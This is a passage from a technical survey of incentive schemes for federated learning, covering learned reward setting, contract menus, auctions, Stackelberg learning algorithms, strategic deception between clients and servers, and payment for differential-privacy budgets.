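where $\theta$ stands for the client's computing resources and $\mu$ for the bandwidth it expects. If a client expects a bandwidth of 0.5, a reward of 0.1225 attracts it only if its resources are at least 0.5. The share of clients that accept this offer is therefore also the share with resources above 0.5. The server keeps such a tally for each threshold and adds a margin that is larger for thresholds it has seldom tried, which encourages it to test them again.

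Xin and colleagues prove that the solution the server settles on has a cost within a small distance of the minimum, set by how finely the server divides the possible rewards. This bound does not cover what the server overpays while learning. The objective also seems incomplete, because the server minimises its expected payment to each arriving client and could do that by offering so little that hardly anybody joins. A working version would also have to count the value of the clients it turns away.

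In their experiments with 2,000 arrivals, adjusting the reward instead of keeping it fixed improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on FEMNIST (a set of handwritten characters), 1.5 on MNIST and only 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

### Where would the odds come from?

Kang and colleagues assume that the server learned the odds "from previous observations", and Ding and colleagues mention market research, but neither group describes how to do this. *Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) criticises several contract schemes, including the one by Ding and colleagues, for relying on prior knowledge of clients' private information.

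A server can be quite wrong about the odds and still keep most of its expected profit. If the server in the example believes there is a 90% chance that the client is cheap, when the odds are really even, it offers to buy only 0.03 units from a costly client. Its expected profit falls by 13%, from 2.67 to 2.31. If it believes the chance is 10%, its expected profit falls by 4%. In both cases each client still chooses the offer meant for it, because the conditions that make the menu truthful don't depend on the odds.

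A mistake about the costs themselves can do more damage. Suppose the costly client's unit cost is 2.1 and the server estimates it at 2. The smaller offer pays 0.89 for data that costs the client 0.93, so the client refuses and the server's expected profit drops by a third, to 1.78. If the server instead assumes 2.1 when the cost is 2, it pays slightly too much and its expected profit falls by less than 2%. It is therefore safer for the server to overestimate the cost slightly than to underestimate it.

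For phones, the server could use the sales figures of popular models to estimate how likely each computing cost is, but these would not show how much owners care about their battery or their time. Records of earlier offers would show this indirectly, and the server would need only the number of clients that accepted each offer, not their names. To estimate an acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points, it would have to make the same offer to about 400 clients, which is easy with phones.

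A server cannot estimate the odds of each cost type from a dozen hospitals, so any odds it used would be little more than its opinion of those twelve institutions. Hospitals may also differ in too many ways to fit a short list of types. Menus and Bayesian prices therefore have the best statistical basis for phones, although Google appears to recruit phones without paying. For a small consortium, an auction seems more realistic, provided the server can do without some of the members.

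### What clients still disclose

All these schemes give clients a reason to be honest, but they also reveal clients' costs to the server. In Vickrey's sealed-bid auction, the server learns the exact cost of every bidder, including those it doesn't hire. With a menu, a client that picks the 4-unit offer reveals that its cost is 1. The revelation principle doesn't help with privacy, because it compares schemes only by what the players earn, not by what the server learns.

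Some methods require clients to disclose less than others. The server could run the auction by announcing a high price and lowering it until only one client remains. In the example with costs of €3, €5 and €8, the client with the highest cost leaves at €8 and the next at €5, where the auction ends. The winner receives €5 as before, but the server learns only that its cost is below €5. A menu can also reveal less if the same offer suits everyone, because accepting it doesn't distinguish a client from the rest. In simulations with two types of participant, Wang and colleagues found that a single offer was more likely to be the best contract when high-cost participants were common.

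| Scheme | What the server must know beforehand | What it learns about a client |
|---|---|---|
| Auction with sealed bids | Nothing about costs | Its exact cost |
| Auction with a falling price | Nothing about costs | Its exact cost if it loses, an upper limit if it wins |
| Pay-what-you-contribute | Every client's cost per example | Detailed statistics of its data |
| Contract menu | The possible types and their odds | Its type, if each type has its own offer |
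| Single offer | The odds, or enough past answers to estimate them | Whether its cost is above or below the payment |

What the server learns about a client's costs matters most if it deals with that client again. After a hospital chooses the 4-unit offer, the next time the server can offer it a payment of just 4 for 4 units, which eliminates the hospital's information rent. The hospital keeps its rent only if the server commits to ignoring earlier choices, for example in a contract that fixes the menu for several years. No such commitment is needed for a phone that participates once and has no identifier.

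## Can the server learn the right payment from clients' behaviour?

A server that uses the same clients repeatedly can post a payment, see how much they contribute, and try a slightly different payment next time, instead of asking about their costs.

Suppose the server in the shared-reward example starts with a reward of 2.50, although 4.50 would be best. Its two clients contribute 0.455 units of data in total, and the server's payoff is 1.247. It then tries 2.60, and its payoff rises to 1.271, a slope of about 0.24 per unit of reward. If the server always raises the reward by twice the slope it has just measured, it moves from 2.50 to 2.98, and after ten adjustments it offers 4.28, which brings its payoff within 0.2% of the maximum. The server has used only the total amount of data it received and its own valuation of that data.

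### An algorithm that needs no model of the clients

*Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this kind of trial and error and a proof that it converges. The leader does not know the followers' payoff functions or which choices are open to them. It can set several numbers at once, such as separate prices for 40 clients.

Testing 40 prices one at a time would be slow, so the algorithm changes all of them together. Each round of its outer loop has four steps:

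1. The leader picks a random direction and makes a second list of prices by moving the current list a small distance $\delta$ in that direction.
2. It announces each list to the followers. Under each list, they adjust their choices $K$ times, which is the inner loop.
3. The leader observes the followers' final choices under both lists and calculates its own loss for each.
4. It moves the prices away from the list that did worse, and moves them further if the difference was large.

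In symbols, the new prices are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{d}{\delta}\,\big[f(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t) - f(x_t, y_t)\big]\,v_t.$$

Here $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ are the two lists, $y_t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ are the followers' final choices, and $f$ is the leader's loss. $v_t$ is the random direction, $d$ is the number of prices, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A single random direction can mislead the leader, but over many rounds the moves average to roughly the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

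The inner loop exists because followers rarely find their best choices immediately. Clients that split a reward have to react to each other, and may need several attempts before their choices stop changing. The leader doesn't need to know the rule they use to adjust.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if $K$ is large enough, the slope of the leader's loss, squared and averaged over the random choices, falls to about

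$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

at the best point in $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. To make this limit ten times smaller, the leader needs a hundred times as many rounds. Forty prices need 1,600 times as many rounds as one price. The inner loop grows much more slowly. If every adjustment halves the followers' distance from equilibrium, 1,000 rounds require 5 adjustments per trial for one price and 16 for forty.

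A slope of zero means only that small changes no longer help. With a further condition on the shape of the loss, the algorithm ends at a point better than any nearby, though a better one may exist further away. The shared-reward example has only one peak, so this problem doesn't arise there.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Each list of prices must lead to exactly one equilibrium, the followers must approach it quickly, and both the equilibrium and the leader's loss must change smoothly with the prices. The leader must also be free to choose any prices, which rules out a fixed budget.

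The smoothness condition fails when clients can leave. In the version of the example where each client also has a fixed cost of 0.5, the higher-cost client stays away at any reward below about 6.7, and the server then gets almost no data. If the server starts at a reward of 2.50, each cut raises its payoff, so it ends at zero and forgoes the 1.26 it could have earned. Starting at 9 also fails, because the payoff rises as the reward falls towards 6.7, and the next cut drives the higher-cost client away.

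Maheshwari and colleagues tested the algorithm on road tolls in a simulation of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The planner wanted to reduce congestion and could see the traffic on every road, but didn't know how many people were travelling between each pair of places. All 12 runs, each from a random starting point, ended with about the same result.

The simulated drivers followed a fixed rule for changing routes, so the test couldn't show how real people would react. The method would also be slow in federated learning. Each run had 1,000 rounds, with two sets of tolls per round, and the drivers adjusted three times to each set. If each adjustment took one round of training, a run would take 6,000 training rounds, as many as it takes to train some phone models from start to finish. A server with millions of phones could save time by offering different payments to different groups at once, because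 large random groups respond alike on average, but a consortium of twelve hospitals is too small to do this.

### How many trials does learning take?

Most theorems on the number of trials concern games in which both players have finitely many actions. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009), Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala consider a leader who announces the probability of taking each of $d$ actions, as a security service might when it patrols at random. The follower then picks one of $k$ responses.

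Small changes in the odds usually leave the response unchanged, so the possible odds divide into regions, one for each response. The leader finds the boundaries by binary search. It takes two strategies that draw different responses, tries the one halfway between them, and repeats with whichever half still contains a change. The same method finds the lowest price a hospital will accept in ten offers if there are 1,024 possible prices. Once the leader knows all the boundaries, it can calculate its best strategy as if it knew the follower's payoffs.

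With high probability, this takes a number of trials of the order of

$$Fk\log k + dk^2L,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the solution exactly. $F$ is the inverse of the smallest region's share of the space, and it can be enormous. If a response is best for only one strategy in a million, the leader needs about a million random trials to come across it.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, found a method that needs only moderately more trials as the required precision increases. The number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of either the leader's or the follower's actions, and they proved that no method can avoid this. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, then showed that the 2019 method can fail, and that it can need exponentially many trials if it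 picks strategies with too many digits. It also relies on followers to break ties in the algorithm's favour. Their method avoids these problems, but its number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of either player's actions.

These limits are too pessimistic for payments because they allow the follower's payoffs to follow no pattern. Clients normally contribute more when they are paid more, and a server can exploit this. According to *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022), a seller who has to learn how demand depends on price can keep its total loss, compared with always charging the best price, to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Over four times as many rounds, the total loss about doubles, so the average loss per round about halves.

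Clients may be learning too, since a phone's software might not know how much battery a training round uses until it has tried one. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, studied games in which both sides learn from noisy results. A standard learning method, called UCB, adds a bonus to the average result of each option, with larger bonuses for options it has rarely tried, and picks the option with the highest total. They proved that if both sides use UCB, the leader may never settle on its best action and may keep losing a similar amount in every round. The follower's early mistakes can make a good offer look bad, and the leader then stops making it.

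Their remedy is for the leader to experiment more. In one version, it acts at random in a share of rounds proportional to $T^{-1/3}$. With a constant of 1, that is 10% of the rounds when there are 1,000 and 1% when there are a million. Apart from this deliberate experimentation, the chance that the leader picks the wrong action in the final round becomes very small. A server that experiments knowingly makes some bad offers, which would be easier to justify to anonymous phone users than to partners in a consortium.

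### Reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues applied learning to the shared-reward game in 2020. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses actions and is adjusted so that those that score well become more likely. The server's network chose the next reward based on the last five rewards and every client's contributions in those periods, and its score was the server's payoff.

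In the test with unit costs of 1.5 and 4, the reward settled at the calculated value of 4.5 within 200 training episodes, and the contributions settled at 0.60 and 0.22. The server also earned much more than when it chose rewards at random or relied on the best reward it had tried.

The result matches the calculated equilibrium well, but the problem was easy. The server had to find a single number, and its payoff had a single peak, so the simple adjustments at the start of this section would also have worked, without a network that had 10,000 connections between its two hidden layers alone. The score came from the formula $10\ln(1+X)$, not from the measured accuracy of a trained model, so it lacked the noise of real training.

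The clients also shared their decisions with each other, although Zhan and colleagues give clients' reluctance to do so as a reason for using learning. Each client had its own network, which received the current reward and the other clients' past contributions, so a hospital using this system would see how much data every other hospital had used.

The clients also trained their networks in a simulator, where they played against each other repeatedly until they reached the Nash equilibrium for the current reward. The simulator needs each client's unit cost to score that client's choices. The clients could calculate their own scores and send only their simulated contributions, but those contributions would probably reveal their costs too.

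Reinforcement learning papers from 2025 differ in how much the server has to know. *Satisfaction-Aware Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning in Industrial Metaverse* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) considers factory equipment that trains models for a virtual copy of the factory. The server pays each device according to a "satisfaction" score, which rises with the amount and freshness of its data and falls with delay. The device decides how often to refresh its data. Li and colleagues write that their software finds the equilibrium from experience, without other players' private information. They report at least 23.7% higher utility than existing schemes in simulations with the same budget. But the server still needs each device's data size, data age and delay to calculate the score.

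Cao and colleagues use reinforcement learning only for the workers who collect data for the participating organisations. The server's reward still comes from a formula that contains the sum of the organisations' unit costs. *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Mobile Crowdsensing under Incomplete Information* (2026) studies a related market, crowdsensing, in which phones collect measurements for a buyer.

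### What the server finds out while it learns

A server that learns by trial and error never asks for clients' costs, but it may find them out anyway. Each client adds data until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, so the server can calculate unit costs from the contributions at any single reward, even a poor one. In the shared-reward example, the clients contribute 0.331 and 0.124 units of data at a reward of 2.5. From these contributions, the server calculates unit costs of 1.5 and 4, which are exactly the true costs if the contributions are not rounded. It can then calculate the best reward, 4.5, without trying any others.

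The server can also work out a client's cost from one response in the CPU-price game. A client that runs at speed 4 for a price of 4 must have a cost coefficient $\kappa c$ of 0.5. In the participation-price game, each client's cost and its valuation of the model are both unknown, so the server needs responses to two prices. It also observes only whether a client joins, not the probability of joining, so it would have to watch the client for hundreds of rounds at each price to estimate that probability.

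The calculation can give the wrong answer when clients don't respond exactly as the formula predicts. In the table, the true costs are always 1.5 and 4, and the reward is 2.5.

| What happens | Contributions | Costs the server calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Both clients respond exactly | 0.331 and 0.124 | 1.50 and 4.00 |
| The higher-cost client contributes slightly too much by chance | 0.331 and 0.150 | 1.62 and 3.58 |
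| The cheaper client has only 0.3 units of data | 0.300 and 0.133 | 1.77 and 4.00 |

Random errors protect clients only for a while. Averaging over 100 periods makes the errors about ten times smaller if they are independent and the clients' costs stay the same.

A limit on a client's data offers more lasting protection. A client that has used all its data would have used more if it could, so the server learns only that its cost is at most 1.77. If a client contributes nothing, the server learns only that its cost is at least what a unit of data earns, which is 5.5 in the original example.

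Hiding the formula helps only in part. If each unit costs a client more than the last, the calculation still gives the cost of the client's next unit, though not its total cost. If the client also wants the finished model, the calculation gives that cost minus what the improvement in the model is worth to the client. A server that doesn't know which case applies can't interpret the figure with confidence, but it can keep its records and interpret them once it knows.

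The server can learn without seeing each client's contribution. The server that moved from 2.50 to 4.28 used only the total contribution, from which it could work out that the clients' costs add up to 5.5, but not what each client's cost is. It needs the individual contributions to share out the reward, and would need them even if the reward never changed.

### Clients that mislead a learning server

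All these calculations rely on clients doing what is best for them in the current round. Letchford and colleagues rule out attempts to mislead the leader by assuming that either the leader meets a new follower every time or the follower is short-sighted. These assumptions suit phones that take part once, but a hospital that expects to take part for years has a reason to think ahead.

Suppose the server in the menu example first offers a client a payment of 4 for 4 units and, if the client refuses, permanently switches to offering 2 for 1 unit. A low-cost hospital that accepts the first offer breaks even in this period and every later one. If it refuses, it earns 1 in every later period, and the server's profit from it falls from 4 to 2. Refusing gets the hospital the same result as lying about its cost to a server that asks.

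Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) analyse this behaviour, in which a follower consistently acts like a different type, in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. One type of poacher gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2. The other type gains 1 in either area. The ranger's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against the first type and half the time against the second. By acting like the second type, the first type raises its expected payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 1/2 to 0.

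A follower can gain far more than that by lying. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players in effect divide a euro. The leader proposes a split, and the follower can either accept it or take an alternative that leaves the leader with nothing. If the alternative is worth 1 cent to the follower, a leader that learns this will offer 1 cent, but a follower that consistently acts as if the alternative were worth almost a euro gets almost a euro. Birmpas and colleagues also prove that a follower can calculate its best false payoffs efficiently, so computational complexity does not protect the leader.

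Yu and Chen argue that a follower that sees only its own rewards can do no better than respond honestly, but one that also knows the leader's rewards can steer the leader. In their example, steering raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.3 to 0.2. A server therefore takes a risk if it publishes how much it values data, as it must in schemes where clients use this figure to infer their rivals' costs.

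In the worst case, the leader learns nothing useful. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker in a security game can always do best by leading the defender to the strategy the defender would choose against its worst possible enemy. The defender could have worked out that strategy without observing anyone. Payment games are less hostile, since the server and its clients both gain from a deal.

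Deception can even help the server. In the shared-reward example, the client with a unit cost of 1.5 raises its profit from 2.38 to 3.26 by acting as if its cost were 0.5. It contributes more data, its rival cuts back, and the server raises the reward to 5.5. The server's payoff rises from 1.48 to 2.49, while the rival's profit falls from 0.33 to 0.07. Here the lower-cost client wants its cost to seem even lower, whereas clients in the CPU-price game want theirs to seem higher, so whether a learning server has to worry about deception depends on the payment rule.

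### Defences, and what they cost

In both 2019 papers, the leader defends itself by committing in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will act on whatever it learns. The ranger can keep both patrol strategies, except that against the second type it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. That type would then attack area 2. A poacher of the first type that keeps imitating the second must also attack area 2, and it would lose by doing so. If the two types are equally likely, the ranger's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if all poachers were honest and 0 if the first type deceives it.

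For a server buying data, such a policy is a contract menu that the server promises not to change. In the hospital example, the best menu earns the server an average of 2.67 per period, even if clients try to mislead it about their costs. Learning the costs would earn more if clients were honest, but only 2.00 if low-cost clients always pretended to have high costs. A server that expects to be misled should therefore stop trying to learn individual clients' costs and let low-cost clients keep their information rent.

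Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even a roughly optimal policy in every case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if the leader can choose randomly between strategies and must make honesty every type's best choice.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that the leader react slowly. A client misleads the server now to get better offers later, so it gains less if those offers are a long way off. Suppose that its payoff in any period is between 0 and 1, and that it values each period at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If the server waits $D$ periods before it uses a response, the client can gain at most

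$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

from misleading it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 44 periods brings this below 0.1, so the client won't sacrifice more than that in any period. The server then needs a learning method that tolerates small errors.

The server can also collect responses in batches and adjust its offers only between batches. For pricing, this adds a fixed amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the total loss instead of multiplying it. The addition is small over thousands of rounds. But if a consortium of hospitals trains one model a month, 44 periods take more than three and a half years, and its members' costs could easily change in that time.

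Someone has to make sure the server waits. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that passes on the clients' responses late or in batches. They also note that auction designers have used differential privacy for a similar purpose, since it limits how much one participant's behaviour can affect what happens later.

Clients that learn may also need protection from the server. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines a leader that deceives followers using UCB. The leader first gives high rewards for one of the follower's actions, which raises that action's average, and then switches to a strategy that makes a different action better for the follower. In games that meet certain conditions, the leader earns more this way than from any honest commitment. A phone whose software uses past earnings to decide whether to join could be deceived this way by a generous introductory offer,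 unless it gives recent payments more weight than old ones.

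## What changes when clients are selling privacy itself?

In the games so far, clients sell data, computing power or time, and lose some privacy as a side effect. In other games, they sell the privacy itself. Each client adds noise to its updates before sending them, which hides its records but makes the shared model worse, so the server pays it to add less. The useful information hidden from the server is now how much each client minds exposure, which may depend on what is in the client's data.

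### How noise trades against accuracy

A privacy budget, written $\varepsilon$, measures how much exposure a client accepts. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ stays within the budget if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can make a result at most 11% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 15$, up to 3.3 million times, which is almost no guarantee of privacy.

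In *FEDBUD*, where clients choose both a privacy budget and an amount of data, the standard deviation of a client's noise is

$$\sigma = \frac{\eta C}{B\varepsilon}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of records the client uses, $\eta$ is the size of a training step and $C$ is a constant. Halving the budget doubles the noise. The paper's upper limit on the model's loss includes the square of the noise, so that term quadruples. More data reduces the noise needed, so 1,000 records with a budget of 1 need the same noise as 500 records with a budget of 2. A hospital with many records can therefore have strong privacy while losing much less accuracy than a phone with few.

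### An auction for medical records

The theory of selling privacy is older than federated learning. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) considers an analyst who wants to know how many of a hospital's patients have an embarrassing condition. The hospital already holds the records, so the only thing patients can lie about is how much they mind the use of their data.

In this model, selling her data costs a patient $\varepsilon v$, where $v$ is private. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an insurer will reject her, which would cost her €10,000. Her expected loss before the sale is €200, and this is her $v$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sale raises the chance of rejection to at most 2.21%, so her expected loss rises by at most €21. The formula $\varepsilon v$ gives nearly the same figure, €20.

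Suppose 1,000 patients each name their $v$ in a simple auction. The analyst counts the cases among the 900 patients with the lowest figures, adds 50 as a guess for the other 100, and adds random noise with an average size of 100. One record changes the count by at most 1, so this much noise gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each seller receives what the cheapest excluded patient would have charged. If that patient's $v$ is €500, each seller gets 0.01 × €500 = €5, and the analyst pays €4,500 in total. As in Vickrey's auction, a seller can't raise her own payment by naming a higher figure.

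The analyst buys from so many patients because those who ask the highest prices may be the ones with the condition. Leaving out only 100 patients limits the resulting error to 50. Ghosh and Roth prove that an estimate of a given accuracy requires buying at least a certain amount of privacy from at least a certain number of people. No scheme that offers everyone the same price can beat an auction of this kind by more than a small constant factor.

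Ghosh and Roth also designed an auction for an analyst with a fixed budget. This is harder because each seller's cost depends on how many others sell. With 950 sellers, fewer people are left out, so the analyst could halve the noise, but every seller would then lose twice as much privacy. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (2020) criticises their approach for protecting some patients more than they require, which makes the estimate less accurate than it could be.

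### When a high price reveals an illness

The auction pays patients for the use of their records, but not for what their asking prices reveal. That is fine if the prices are unrelated to the records. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits an oncologist and afterwards values her privacy much more. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, and that 60% of them ask for more than €1,000, compared with 5% of the others. A patient who asks for that much has a 57% chance of having cancer. The auction will probably exclude Alice because she is too expensive, so she receives nothing, even though whoever runs the auction has learned that she is probably ill.

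Ghosh and Roth therefore considered a stricter model, in which the analyst must also compensate people for what their prices reveal. They proved that no scheme can produce a useful estimate if all of these conditions hold:

- Valuations can depend on the data in any way.
- Valuations have no upper limit.
- The scheme works by asking people for their valuations.
- Honesty is each person's best choice, whatever the others do.
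- Nobody ever loses by taking part.

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, define precisely what "useful" means here. For $n$ people and any distance smaller than $n/2$, no scheme can guarantee a two-thirds chance that its estimate is within that distance of the true count. With 1,000 patients, an analyst who always answers 500 is within 500 of the true count without collecting any data.

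To do better than a guess, the analyst has to read at least one person's valuation, and it must choose whose to read before knowing how much that person minds. If it promises €100 to anyone whose answer it reads, a patient who loses €1,000 from the disclosure is worse off. If it pays more to people who report higher losses, a patient who loses €50 will claim €1,000. If losses had a known upper limit, the analyst could pay everyone that amount whatever they report, but without a limit no flat payment is sure to be high enough.

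Fleischer and Lyu proved that the result still holds when honesty only has to be the best strategy on average and people only have to break even on average. Weakening those two conditions therefore doesn't help as long as the analyst asks for valuations.

### Three replies and what they give up

In Fleischer and Lyu's solution, the analyst publishes a contract with a different payment for each possible value of the data, and each person accepts or refuses without saying how much they value their privacy. The analyst then checks the records of those who accept.

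A refusal reveals nothing about a patient's health only if ill and healthy patients refuse at the same rate. Suppose healthy patients' costs are spread evenly between €0 and €10, and ill patients' costs between €0 and €100. If the contract pays €8 to healthy patients and €80 to ill ones, 80% of each group accepts. Someone who refuses is then no more likely to be ill than anyone else, and the analyst can estimate the total number of ill patients by dividing the number who accept by 0.8.

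The contract works only if the analyst already knows how costs are distributed in each group. If ill patients' costs run up to €160, only half of them accept €80. With 100 ill patients out of 1,000, the analyst finds 50 cases and estimates a total of about 63. The chance that a patient who refuses is ill also rises from 10% to 22%. To avoid such mistakes, the hospital would have to find out how much ill patients value their privacy, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

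In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) also have a surveyor make offers to randomly chosen people instead of asking them to state their costs. They assume nothing about the distribution of costs, but they had to redefine what a loss of privacy costs a person.

*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) first strengthens the impossibility result, showing, for example, that it still holds if outsiders can't see the payments, or if the privacy guarantee may fail with a small probability. The paper then limits how valuations can depend on data by assuming that people with the sensitive condition value privacy at least as much as they would without it, which seems reasonable for most diseases. Under this assumption, nobody loses by taking part in the paper's scheme, but honesty is the best choice only for people whose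 valuations are not too large. The estimate is accurate only if few people have larger valuations, so the scheme works worst for conditions that many patients value hiding very highly.

### When the server knows what exposure costs

Ghosh and Roth's auction and Fleischer and Lyu's contract both require someone to check the data. A federated learning server can't do this, because the records stay with the client. It also can't easily tell how much noise an update contains. The federated learning models deal mainly with reducing the noise and mostly leave out what a client's price reveals.

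*FEDBUD* assumes the server knows each client's cost of exposure. Clients share a reward according to the logarithm of $B\varepsilon$, where $B$ is the amount of data a client uses and $\varepsilon$ is its privacy budget, so a client earns more by using more data or adding less noise. Its privacy cost is $\beta\varepsilon^2$, where $\beta$ measures how much it minds exposure. Unless it is near its long-run limit on exposure, a client with four times the $\beta$ chooses half the privacy budget.

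In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and 100 rounds, the server's choices settled after 50 to 60 rounds. Raising the total payment about tenfold, from 38 million to 399 million units, reduced the remaining loss by only 1.3%, from 0.001354 to 0.001337, so beyond a certain point the server was paying clients to give up privacy with little improvement to the model.

The privacy budgets were also so large that clients had little guaranteed privacy to sell. One client settled at about 20.7, which would allow a single record to make a result almost a billion times more likely. Ghosh and Roth consider only budgets below 1, since the guarantee means less as $\varepsilon$ grows.

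*CoSIFL* takes the privacy budget into account but does not really pay clients for it. A client's share of the reward depends on how much data it has, how typical that data is, and how reliably it raises an alarm when the shared model seems corrupted. The privacy budget appears in neither the reward nor the client's costs, so a client could add as much noise as it liked without losing money, even though the server's cost formula includes the damage to the model.

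With 100 clients, the paper reports a server cost of 3,509 for *CoSIFL* and between 20,310 and 28,333 for the three other schemes, which included contracts by Ding and colleagues. The text describes the differences as increases of 83% to 88%, but *CoSIFL*'s cost is lower by those percentages, so the other schemes cost roughly six to eight times as much. *CoSIFL*'s cost also falls almost exactly tenfold, from 35,000 with 10 clients to 3,509 with 100. The table may therefore show the cost per client, in which case the total hardly changed.

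*CoSIFL*'s noise did protect the records in a separate test on CIFAR-10. Attackers tried to tell whether particular images were in the training data. Without noise, their attacks scored above 0.74, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. At noise levels of 1 or more, they did little better than guessing.

A server can also reward clients who add less noise with a better chance of selection. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) makes a client's chance of joining a round proportional to its privacy budget, so a client with three times another's budget is three times as likely to be picked first. This brings back the problem that made Ghosh and Roth's analyst buy from nearly everyone. If people with an illness choose small budgets, the server will rarely train on their data.

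### When the server doesn't know

*Trade Privacy for Utility* was an early attempt to set payments without knowing clients' privacy costs. The server offers each client a payment, sees how much noise the client removes, and adjusts the next offer. Clients learn in the same way, and each side adjusts faster when it is earning less than its average strategy would. In simulations with 100 clients and MNIST, this method settled sooner than ordinary reinforcement learning. A greedy method settled fastest but produced the worst model.

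The published payoff formula appears to contain an error. It subtracts a cost proportional to the noise the client adds, so a client would gain by removing noise even without payment. In the experiment, clients removed more and more noise as payments fell. The paper attributes this to high initial payments, but the faulty formula would produce the same pattern if the simulation used it.

The server in that game has to know how much noise each client adds. Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, found a way round this. Their clients want a good model but also privacy, and each adds too much noise because the others bear most of the damage. In the worst case, the clients' combined cost can exceed the best achievable cost by any factor. To discourage this, the server charges client $i$

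$$\beta_i\left(\tilde{w}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \tilde{w}_j\right)^2 - q,$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the client's noisy update, $N$ is the number of clients, $\beta_i$ sets the size of the penalty and $q$ is a refund that makes the charges cancel out on average. A noisier update is usually further from the average. With 100 clients who all add the same noise, a client that doubles its own can expect to pay almost four times the penalty.

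The formula for the expected penalty includes only the noise, as if clients' updates would otherwise be the same. A hospital with unusual patients would also send updates far from the average, and would be penalized for having the data that would most improve the model.

To set the penalties, the server still has to know how much each client cares about privacy. If it doesn't know, clients report this themselves, and the server uses the probability of each client type to set rewards for honesty. The proof covers only cases in which all clients are honest, all lie, or all give the same answer. It omits the usual test of truthfulness, in which a single client lies while the others are honest.

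Hong and Duan tested the scheme on MNIST with 100 clients, each with 1,000 training images. Each client gave privacy a weight of 0.25 or 0.75 and model quality the remaining weight. The charges lowered the clients' combined cost, most when the two types were equally common, but the paper shows the size of the reduction only in a graph.

Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, replace money with tokens. The server announces a required budget $\varepsilon_a$. In the simplest version, a client that meets it earns just enough tokens each round to buy the updated model, and unused tokens expire. A client with a smaller budget can't afford the model and has to leave, while one with a larger budget gives up privacy for nothing. Every client that stays therefore chooses exactly $\varepsilon_a$, and it stays as long as

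$$V(t+1) - V(t) \ge c(\varepsilon_a),$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of the model after round $t$ and $c$ is the client's cost of exposure per round. The server can apply this rule without knowing anyone's cost. It does have to find a suitable $\varepsilon_a$ by trial and error, because later rounds improve the model less and clients eventually quit if the requirement is too high.

With three clients and 50 rounds on MNIST, everyone quit after round 10 at a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 25$ and after round 42 at $\varepsilon = 17$, but stayed to the end at $\varepsilon = 15$. With ten clients and $\varepsilon = 20$, all quit at round 28. When two groups of five took turns, they stayed, because each client got two rounds of improvement for one round of exposure. Pagoti and colleagues chose the formulas for the model's value and the cost of exposure themselves, so these figures can't show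 what real hospitals would accept. Even $\varepsilon = 15$ gives almost no formal privacy protection.

The server also trusts clients to state their budgets honestly. Pagoti and colleagues argue that a client wouldn't lie, because extra noise would spoil the model it wants. But their proof assumes that one client can't improve the model by adding less noise. If so, one client that adds more noise probably does little harm, and it could claim a budget of 15, use a budget of 1 and still collect its tokens.

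### Does any model protect the valuation too?

The table compares what the server needs with what it can find out about how much a client minds exposure.

| Model | What the server must know about clients | What it learns about a client's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| *Trade Privacy for Utility* | How much noise each client removes | An estimate, from responses to different payments |
| Hong and Duan | The odds of each valuation, and every individual update | The valuation that the client reports |
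| Pagoti and colleagues | Each client's stated budget | Whether the latest improvement is worth the exposure |
| *CoSIFL* | Each client's budget, data cost, delay, alarm reliability and how typical its data is | The budget, which may reflect the valuation |
| *FEDBUD* | Each client's costs of exposure and computing | The exact valuation, which it needs in advance |

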